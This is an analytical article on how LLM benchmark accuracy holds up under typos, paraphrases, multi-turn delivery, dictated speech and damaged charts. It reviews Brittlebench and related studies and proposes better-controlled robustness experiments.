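Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, who developed *Brittlebench*, conclude that a model's average performance is not enough to infer its robustness. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using 15 perturbations in four groups. (They have since revised the paper, so older citations may give different figures.)

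Word-level edits add typos, delete common small words, merge or split words, or insert extra spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary or the sentence structure, or rewords the question freely.

These edits are meant to preserve meaning. As a check, GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. It rated 99.8% of them as keeping all the crucial information. The other five had damage to important words, such as "greater than" in a comparison. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases.

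The check shows that a reader could still answer nearly all of the questions, but it doesn't show that they were as easy to read as before. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of containing a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

The table gives the drop in accuracy for the two commercial models, averaged over the six benchmarks. The "worst" columns give the published result for each group, which is the drop for its most harmful variant. The "mean" columns average the published drops for all variants in the group.

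| Group | Variants | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | Claude Opus 4.5, mean | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding | 3 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Augmentation | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The two models have different weaknesses. Paraphrasing hardly affected Claude, but it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about five points. These figures are imprecise because they depend on only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's worst paraphrasing drop, for example, runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

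Two Qwen models are a clearer example of a more accurate model being less robust. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 78.5% on the unchanged questions, and the one with 4 billion scored 75.7%. Adding quotation marks at each end of the text lowered the larger model's score to 62.0% and the smaller model's to 68.5%.

Such reversals can change a leaderboard. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were probably small. If only two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation between the rankings is still 0.94. When models answered without worked examples, the average correlation was at least 0.80 for every perturbation except quotation marks (0.67) and line breaks (0.63). Neighbouring models can also swap places by chance, and the researchers did not rerun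 the unchanged questions to measure how often.

Combining perturbations did much more damage. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by up to about 45%. The order of the edits also mattered. For instance, typos added after a persona can damage the persona too, but a persona added after the typos stays intact. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether stronger models also have trouble with combined edits.

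### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to prompt changes. Wang uses a similar method to separate differences between questions from randomness in a model's answers.

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model gets right, and let p be its accuracy over all questions and versions. An answer y differs from the overall accuracy by

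y − p = (y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p).

The variance is the average of the square of this difference. When the right-hand side is squared, it produces a cross term, 2(y − pᵢ)(pᵢ − p), but this averages to zero because the differences between a question's answers and their own average cancel out. The variance of a set of zeros and ones with average p is p(1 − p), so with n questions the result is

p(1 − p) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p)² + (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

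The first sum is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others. The second is large when the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. *Brittlebench* defines the brittleness score as the second sum's share of the total.

Suppose a test has two questions with four versions each. The model always gets question A right and gets question B right half the time.

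| Question | Results on four versions | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right, right, right, right | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| B | Right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the difference in difficulty and 0.125 from prompt sensitivity. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

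In the *Brittlebench* results, prompt sensitivity accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty accounted for more of it on the other four benchmarks.

A brittleness score depends partly on skill, because a model can lower its score by getting more questions wrong in every version. If the tester adds a question C that the model gets wrong in all four versions, overall accuracy falls to 0.5 and the total variance rises to 0.25, while the average sensitivity falls to 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The brittleness score falls to one third, half its previous value, even though the model's answers to A and B haven't changed.

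The score also depends on the choice of perturbations. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set would raise it, so the finding that prompts account for half the variance applies only to these 15 perturbations.

### Random answers that look like sensitivity

*Brittlebench* has only one answer to each version of a question. If the model were guessing on question B, it could easily get two versions right and two wrong even if the wording had no effect. The calculation would still count all of that variation as an effect of the prompt.

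To separate the two, the tester has to ask each version several times. Let pᵢⱼ be the model's success rate on version j of question i. With k versions of each question, the variance then has three parts:

p(1 − p) = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p)² + (1/nk) Σᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ)² + (1/nk) Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ).

These are difficulty, prompt sensitivity and randomness between runs. Suppose the tester asks each version of B ten times. If the model answers two versions correctly every time and the other two incorrectly every time, the 0.125 comes entirely from prompt sensitivity. If it answers every version correctly five times out of ten, the 0.125 comes entirely from randomness.

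Romanou and colleagues derive the three-part formula and describe their published figures as an upper limit on prompt sensitivity. They set Claude's temperature to zero, which reduces randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how far the true prompt sensitivity is below that limit.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output much more than randomness does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that look at a series of images and rate how far a task has progressed. The researchers sent each of 300 pairs of image series and instructions to the same model ten times. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so randomness explains little of the paraphrase effect in those models. Rating progress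 is very different from answering exam questions, so the ratio may not apply to *Brittlebench*, but repeating identical requests would work as a check there too.

### How much consistency accuracy produces by itself

The argument that robustness follows skill also depends on separating robustness from the consistency that high accuracy produces by itself. A model that is nearly always right will give many consistent answers, because there is usually only one right answer.

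Suppose a model has a 96% chance of answering any question correctly, and its answers are independent. The probability that it answers a question correctly 24 times in a row is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. At 90% accuracy the probability is 8%, and at 80% it is 0.5%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this calculation as their chance baseline. On IMDB, where the models scored between 95% and 97%, the baseline predicts consistency on 33% to 54% of the reviews, but the models were consistent on 81% to 94%. The researchers interpret the difference as robustness that high accuracy alone can't explain.

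However, the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard, while real questions vary in difficulty. A model might get the same 96 of 100 reviews right in every configuration and the other four wrong. Its accuracy would be 96%, but its consistency would be 100%, since there are only two possible labels. With the same accuracy, a model could instead make one mistake across the 24 configurations on each of 96 reviews, and its consistency would be only 4%. In the observed results, the models' errors cluster on certain reviews. That would happen on almost any test that mixes easy and difficult questions, so it isn't strong evidence that mastery makes a model robust.

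A better baseline would be to give each model the same configuration of every question 24 times. If a model were consistent on 95% of the reviews when nothing changed and on 85% when the configuration changed, the ten-point difference would measure the effect of the configurations. Neither this study nor *Brittlebench* includes such a comparison.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The 92.4% figure largely reflects differences between easy and hard datasets. It is good evidence that a model will be more consistent on film reviews than on graduate-level science, but a buyer usually needs to choose between models for the same task. On IMDB, accuracy varied by two points between models, while consistency varied by 13. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, within a point of each other. But the larger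 model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention the gpt-oss result but consider such differences small compared with the overall trend. A 22-point difference between equally accurate models is still large enough to matter to a buyer. Part of it could be randomness, because half of the configurations used the higher temperature and each configuration ran only once. That part would reflect how predictable the models are rather than how well they handle varied input.

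ToRR shows another problem with pooling the results. Its robustness score for a question is higher when the model's scores vary less between versions, so a model that always fails also counts as robust. On a task as difficult as FinQA, robustness doesn't rise steadily with skill. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness of the 14 models, at 63%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47%, with robustness of 59%. Models in the middle, with accuracy of about 30%, had the lowest robustness, at 47%.

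The *Brittlebench* results partly support both sides. Across its eight models, baseline accuracy has a correlation of −0.85 with the average of the four worst-variant drops, so more accurate models tended to lose less. But this depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which had by far the lowest accuracy and the largest drop. Without it, the correlation is only −0.30. A very weak model is likely to be fragile too, but accuracy predicted robustness poorly among the other seven models, which scored between 65% and 82%. Seven models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

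### Are all perturbations alike?

The finding that perturbations act as arbitrary noise concerns their effect on average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. It also rests on a measure that makes effects look small. In right-or-wrong scores, most of the variance comes from the questions and from chance, so even an important effect may explain a small share of it. The largest effect was on RewardBench, a test of judging other models' responses, where average accuracy was 73%. An effect that explains 0.5% of the variance there corresponds to a standard deviation between conditions of

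√(0.005 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. That is as large as many of the drops in *Brittlebench*. On IMDB, the same calculation gives about 0.2 points, so the perturbations do seem harmless when the task is very easy.

The 24 configurations also included no typos, deleted words or split words. On the *Brittlebench* questions, typos lowered every model's score by at least 4 points, while putting spaces around punctuation lowered only GPT-5's score by more than about 1 point. The perturbations are therefore not interchangeable once the set includes heavier ones.

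*Brittlebench* reports the worst variant in each group, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. A group with six variants has more chances than a group with three to include a very harmful one, and more chances for bad luck to produce a large drop. If the word-level group had only three of its variants, chosen at random, its worst drop would average 5.4 points instead of 6.5 for Claude, and 8.0 instead of 9.3 for GPT-5. Word-level edits would still be the most harmful group for both models, so the number of variants explains only part of the difference. Averaging the variants changes the comparison more for GPT-5, whose average drop is 5.5 points for word-level edits and 5.0 for paraphrases.

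GPT-5 is also unusual in losing a similar amount, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, on ten of the 15 variants, including several that hardly affected the other models. These losses may have a common cause, although the paper doesn't identify one. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its baseline accuracy was 74.0%, below that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures are therefore a poor guide to GPT-5 with its normal reasoning, let alone to the models that have replaced it.

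More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. When Romanou and colleagues told it to think step by step, its accuracy on unchanged questions rose from 92.0% to 93.0%, and its average drop under three word-level edits fell by a statistically significant amount, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit for gpt-4.1 when nonsense came before the question, so the value of reasoning may depend on the model and the kind of edit.

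### When the scoring is at fault

A model can also lose marks because the scoring software fails to recognise its answer, which has nothing to do with skill or robustness. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on ARC, a set of school science questions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, average accuracy appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. The scorer read only the first character of each response, and a response that begins with reasoning usually starts with a word such as "The" rather than the answer. Searching the same responses for the final answer gave an accuracy of 75.5%.

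*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies to rigid scoring. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy varied little between prompts. A lenient judge could hide some real errors, but the study found similarly low variation with well-designed automatic scoring.

Some of the most dramatic *Brittlebench* results may be partly due to scoring. On the HumanEval programming problems, word-level edits reduced the accuracy of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged spelling into its programs, writing names such as "numbe r" that stopped the code from running even when its logic was sound. This is a failure for someone who wants working code, but not a loss of programming skill.

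The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.8% on the unchanged problems and 65.6% with augmentation. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 87.0% for the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, though with a different prompt. Llama's baseline was unusually low and its score rose when the prompt got longer, which suggests that the original format caused problems for either the model or the scorer.

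The same three word-level edits lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by only 2.8 points in the reasoning experiment when Claude answered without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the difference could arise because the reasoning experiment left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer. Weighting could also contribute, since the main results weight each benchmark equally, while the reasoning experiment gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions.

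### Evidence from agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times as written and also received five paraphrases of it. The researchers define prompt robustness as

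R = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on originals, 1).

Dividing by baseline accuracy is meant to separate robustness from skill, so a model that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both score 0.9. On this measure, the models differed considerably, and the latest ones generally showed only modest improvements. Robustness had no systematic relationship with the three difficulty levels of the general tasks, which conflicts with the view that difficulty determines robustness. But larger models were generally more robust, which fits the view that robustness improves with ability.

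The measure includes chance losses but not chance gains, because the ratio can't exceed 1. Even a model unaffected by paraphrasing will tend to score slightly below 1, especially with only 26 tasks. The two studies could also both be right, because a ratio of accuracies differs from the strict agreement that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured. On harder tasks, a model might change more of its answers without losing a larger share of its accuracy.

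Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between robustness and size among ten models. On a sentiment task, accuracy varied between prompts by 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 50 points for the larger Mistral 7B. However, size is only a rough measure of skill, and all ten models had fewer than 8 billion parameters.

### An experiment that would decide

Accuracy can't replace a robustness test, since models with similar accuracy can respond very differently to the same edits. The existing evidence can't show whether a model's robustness carries over from one task to another. To find out, a tester would have to compare models at equal skill, question by question, and measure randomness separately.

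The tester would ask several models each unchanged question about 20 times and use half the answers to estimate each model's success rate on each question. Questions that a model gets right at least 95% of the time would form one group, and those it gets right 60% to 80% of the time would form another. The other half of the answers would provide the baseline, so that the same lucky answers don't affect both the choice of questions and the measurement.

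Every model would then answer the same edited questions, at the same severity levels, about ten times per version. One of the edits should be a harmless control, such as the fixed irrelevant sentence that Yang and colleagues put before a prompt. The scorer should accept a correct answer in any readable format. With five models, four tasks, 200 questions per task and six edits, the experiment would need 320,000 answers, about two and a half times as many as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected. The models should include some that are close in accuracy, such as the two gpt-oss models, and current commercial models, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out.

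If robustness follows skill, the models should lose about the same amount within each group, and almost nothing on questions they have mastered. If robustness is a separate property, some models should lose more than others at the same initial success rate, and those same models should also lose more on new questions and other tasks. The most fragile model may also differ by task and edit. In that case, no single robustness score could describe a model, and a tester would need results for each combination of task and edit.

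## What changes when the input is a conversation, speech or an image?

*Brittlebench* and *FLUKE* both edit a single typed message and score a single reply. Users also add details over several messages, dictate requests, and send photographs of pages or charts. These inputs can cause failures that no edit to a typed question reproduces. For example, a speech recogniser may transcribe a number incorrectly, or a model may answer before the user has finished explaining and then build on its mistake.

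To measure a channel's effect, the tester needs a matched control, an input that carries the same information without the feature under study. The table shows possible controls for the earlier problem about a baker who packs 6 boxes of 8 rolls and sells 30.

| Channel | Test input | Matched control | Parts that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | The problem with typing errors | The same text without errors | Language model |
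| Conversation | "How many rolls are left?", with the numbers in later messages | The same pieces in one message | Language model, and any search system it relies on |
| Speech | A recording of someone asking the question | An exact typed transcript | Speech recogniser, software that tidies the transcript, language model |
| Image | A blurred photograph of the page | A sharp photograph of the same page | Image encoder, language model |

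The image encoder is the part that converts a picture into numbers the language model can use.

### A request in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took requests from existing benchmarks and revealed them gradually instead of all at once. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The researchers split this into five pieces. The first contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the rest supply the circumstances and the numbers. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. The conversation ends when the model being tested gives the correct answer (5 hours) or the pieces run out.

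The score on the full request is the baseline. The researchers also gave each model all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. A low score on the list would suggest that splitting the request had lost information or made it harder to understand. If a model does well on the list but badly in the conversation, the gradual delivery is to blame. The drop therefore has two parts:

full − conversation = (full − list) + (list − conversation).

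The table gives average scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the 15 models in the experiment.

| Task | Full request | List | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Writing captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
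| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On database queries, GPT-4.1 lost 47 points, 6.5 from the rewording and 40.5 from the gradual delivery. Across all models and tasks, scores averaged about 95% of the baseline on the list and about 61% in conversation. The study's headline loss of 39% is therefore relative to the baseline, not a drop of 39 points. Every model lost at least a third of its baseline score on average, including the two that reason step by step before answering.

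Scores fall only slightly on the list version, partly because of how the researchers chose the requests. They rejected any request whose list version scored below 80% of the full version's score in trial runs. This makes the list a better control, but the 95% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much rewording usually lowers scores. The comparison with conversation may understate how much conversation lowers scores, because a model could attempt an answer several times during a conversation but only once when given the full request.

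Splitting a task across several messages doesn't by itself make models perform worse. In a translation test where each message added two sentences, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did noticeably worse than when it received the whole document at once. The models could translate each sentence without waiting for the rest, whereas Jay's problem can't be solved until the model has all the numbers.

Forgetting earlier messages can't fully explain the losses either. In a test on four of the tasks, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating all the pieces in one message. This reminder raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when a list of the pieces was the only message. Since the reminder contained everything the model needed, something in the earlier conversation must still have lowered its score.

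The model's own early answers are a likely cause. On the coding and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the requests that prompt early answers may also be harder. A tester could check whether early answers are the cause by removing the model's replies from the conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) includes this control in a similar benchmark.

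That benchmark also shows how a split request can go wrong. Eight people checked its 504 generated conversations and found that the lists of details a model supposedly needed before answering repeatedly included some that only confirmed what a reader would assume by default. A model that didn't wait for those details would seem to have answered too early, even though it had enough information. After repairs and removals, 423 conversations remained.

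### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether models had become less able or less predictable. For each request, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S).

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten requests. If it always completes six of them and never completes the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it completes each of nine requests in six or seven runs out of ten and never completes the last, it can do nearly all of the work but not dependably, so its average aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

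When models received the request through a conversation instead of in full at the start, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Scores for the best and worst conversations about the same request typically differed by about 50 points.

These measures exaggerate the contrast between aptitude and unreliability on tasks scored as right or wrong. Any request that a model completes in two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's success rate on a request falls from 100% to 20%, its aptitude doesn't change. The result still shows that many failures occur on requests the model can sometimes complete, so a second attempt is worthwhile. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and put all their requirements in the first message.

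Making the model's output less random did little to make it more reliable in conversation. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o had an unreliability of 2.8 points on full requests but about 30 in conversation, where a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange.

### Newer models

Laban's team has repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to a short news item from early 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

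A larger replication found smaller losses on a different task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up 750 factual questions that require combining several facts. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the answer key. When the models answered from memory, the average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0. Rewording accounted for 2.5 points of the loss and gradual delivery for 1.5. Without the list control, the full 4-point loss would have looked like an effect of conversation.

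In most of the experiment, a search system also found passages for the model to read. When the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, scores fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7% of the baseline. Some of this loss came from worse search results. With BM25, a standard keyword method, the top five results contained 45.6% of the necessary passages for the full question but 18.6% for the list of clues. The language models also made poor use of the passages they were given. Even when the search had found every necessary passage both for the full question and during the conversation, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

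GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest both on the full questions and in conversation, but its score was 5.4 points lower in conversation. Google's Gemma 4 31B ranked fifth on the full questions and lost only 0.7 points in conversation, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Across all the models, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, the same pattern as in the original study.

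Real users also change what they want during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses simulated users who add details, correct earlier ones and move from one task to a related one. For example, a user who wants a restaurant in New York may change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. In the main test, each kind of change occurs twice. The conversation always ends on the original benchmark question, so the original answer key still applies.

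| Task (number of questions) | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (200) | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Searching for information (100) | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Repairing software (50) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

The losses in maths are much too large to be due to chance. The software results are less certain, because GPT-5.5's drop of 6 points represents only three problems. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the same task, at least partly because it reached the limit of 100 tool calls per message. Tack and colleagues found that models spent most of their calls looking through the code instead of changing or running it.

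A model can also break something it got right earlier in the conversation. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked on 542 programming tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had previously been correct. Testing only the newest requirement would miss these losses, so the tester has to repeat the earlier checks after each turn.

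### Speech and typing

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 changes that occur when people dictate with six that occur when they type. It tests five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Three contain school maths problems, one covers Python programming, and two use multiple-choice questions, one on science and the other on common misconceptions. The control is the original question, given to the same model with the same settings.

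The typing changes imitate particular slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key or missing a space, and do not change the numbers. Two of the speech changes imitate ways of talking. One is conversational, as in "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper", and the other sounds more like a prepared talk. Several other speech changes imitate dictation software that uses a language model to clean up a transcript before sending it, so the chat model receives a rewritten request that the user may never have checked.

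The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five models and five repetitions of the experiment.

| Change | GSM8K maths | Python | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | 5.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Prepared speech | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Transcript tidied, order kept | 6.6 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Transcript shortened | 26.3 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
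| Neighbouring key | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Letters swapped | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Missing space | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

On maths and programming, speech lowered scores by an average of 6 to 7 points more than typing did, and the drop was larger for speech in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The two multiple-choice sets showed no clear difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that the input channel matters only when a model has to work out the answer itself. However, they left the answer options unedited, so the options may have supplied information that the question had lost. A floor effect is also possible on the science questions, where the models' baseline was only 32.6%.

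Across all six benchmarks, speech lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7% of the baseline, and typing lowered it by 3.0%. The average for speech would be 6.8% without the shortened transcripts, which lowered accuracy by 24.1%. According to a model used as a judge, only 73% of the shortened versions still asked the original question, and the loss on those was 14.9%. Much of the chat models' apparent weakness therefore came from the rewriting step.

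Hesitations explain only part of the drop in accuracy; sentence structure also contributed. Adding "um" and other fillers to written questions lowered accuracy, but removing them from the conversational transcripts didn't restore it. In one written question, each DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered that they had 1,509 plays left. In the conversational version, the limit came in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to the two DVDs combined and answered 509.

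Hu and colleagues read 20 such failures and found no arithmetic mistakes. In 11, the model had misapplied or dropped a fact, and in five it had lost track of the final question. In another three, the rewriting had changed the meaning, although the judge had approved those versions.

The paper advises makers of dictation software not to restructure what users say. The results support this advice for shortening, but tidying a transcript without changing its order did about as much harm as leaving it unedited. Small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did the rewriting, so commercial dictation software may perform differently.

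Step-by-step reasoning helped more with typing errors than with conversational speech. On 164 maths problems, Qwen3-8B lost 1.8 points to neighbouring-key errors when it reasoned step by step, compared with 6.8 when it didn't. For conversational speech, the loss shrank only from 6.4 points to 5.5. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, and Hu and colleagues warn against assuming that effects would be the same size in commercial assistants.

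The experiment used no audio. A language model wrote the spoken versions, so the results leave out the errors a real speech recogniser would make. Hu and colleagues also decided against synthetic voices, which speak so clearly that a recogniser makes very few mistakes. To test a complete voice system, a tester would record people and give the chat model three versions of each recording: an exact human transcript, the recogniser's transcript, and that transcript after rewriting. Comparing the model's accuracy on the three versions would show how much the recogniser and the rewriting software each reduce it.

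### Damaged charts

*CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about charts. It damaged the charts in ten ways, including blur, warping, faded colours and objects that cover part of the image, and edited the typed questions in five ways. Each change has an easy, a middle and a hard level. The control is the original question with the original chart. Numerical answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the answer key.

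The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Chart: easy | Chart: middle | Chart: hard | Question: easy | Question: middle | Question: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.8 | 85.5 | 75.2 | 49.9 | 82.0 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| ChartInstruct | 66.6 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 16.6 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 |

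ChartInstruct, a model trained specifically on charts, lost 28 points at the easiest level of damage. The two general models in the table lost much less. Moured and colleagues write that even the easy level reduces performance by at least 4%, but their own results show smaller losses for both general models.

They also combine the results into a robustness score. If B is accuracy on the original charts and A is accuracy at one level of damage, the score is the average over the levels of

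R = 1 − (1 − A) / [(A/B)² + 1/B].

The formula doesn't generally give 1 for no loss or 0 for complete failure, although Moured and colleagues describe the scores that way. A model that scores 60% on both original and damaged charts gets 0.85, and one that falls from 60% to zero gets 0.40. A model that falls from 20% to zero gets 0.80, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.795 for damaged charts. The plain drops in accuracy are easier to interpret.

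When a model misreads a damaged chart, the image encoder may have lost a label, or the language model may have reasoned badly from the correct values. Giving the language model the same values as a typed table would help separate these explanations. Severe damage can also remove the information altogether. For example, if fading makes two coloured lines look the same, no model could tell them apart.

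The models in *CHAOS* date from 2023 to 2025. Charts are unusual images because an answer may depend on one small label, whereas a person can often still describe a blurred photograph of a street. The drops in performance on charts are therefore a poor guide to photographs in general.

### Comparing severity across channels

In *CHAOS*, GPT-4o lost more points from damaged charts than from damaged questions at the hard level (27 against 11), but fewer at the easy level (2.6 against 5.9). The order reverses because "easy" and "hard" refer to different amounts of difficulty for charts and questions, so the results don't show that damaged images are worse than damaged text.

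Moured and colleagues used human participants to calibrate only the visual levels. They showed damaged charts to 42 people, starting at the most severe of ten settings and reducing the damage until each person could read the chart and answer a question about it. The hard level is the most severe setting at which anyone answered correctly, and the middle level is the setting at which the most people answered correctly. The easy level is supposed to be a setting at which at least 90% of participants succeed.

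The published counts show that the 90% excludes people who never answered correctly. For warping, 32 of the 42 participants succeeded at the easy level or a more severe one, which is 76% of the whole group but 94% of the 34 who succeeded at all. For fading, only six people ever answered correctly, so the three levels are based on those six. The survey had ten questions for ten kinds of damage, so each calibration apparently comes from a single chart, which may have been unusually easy or difficult.

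Without calibration, strength levels are even less comparable. Blur strength is the width of a smoothing filter, while typing noise strength may be the share of words with an error. Level 3 on one scale need not be as difficult as level 3 on the other, and doubling each number need not do the same harm. A slight blur may leave every label on a chart readable, and a slightly stronger one may make all the small labels unreadable at once. The effect also depends on the question, because a reader may still see which bar is tallest after losing the exact values.

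The effect of typing noise also depends on the kind of error. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters in a question, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Replacement removes letters that a reader needs, whereas the other edits keep them all. Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words contained an error, and then it fell sharply.

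The effect of the number of messages, the obvious measure of severity in a conversation, depends on what the messages do. When Laban and colleagues split 31 requests into between two and eight pieces, two pieces were enough to cause the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and splitting the requests further made little difference. In the experiment by Tack and colleagues, accuracy on maths problems kept falling as they added new details, corrections or changes of task.

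A fairer comparison would use human performance as the common scale. Using one set of questions about charts, the tester could find how much blur and, separately, how much typing noise it takes to reduce people's accuracy from, say, 95% to 80%. If a model then lost 15 points with the typing noise and 40 with the blur, it would be about as robust as people to typing noise and much less robust to blur.

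## How can a failure be traced to its cause?

A cell's name describes how the tester changed the input, but not why the model failed. If accuracy falls in a cell labelled "dialect", the cause could be an unfamiliar verb form, a longer sentence, harder questions or a scorer that can't parse the answers.

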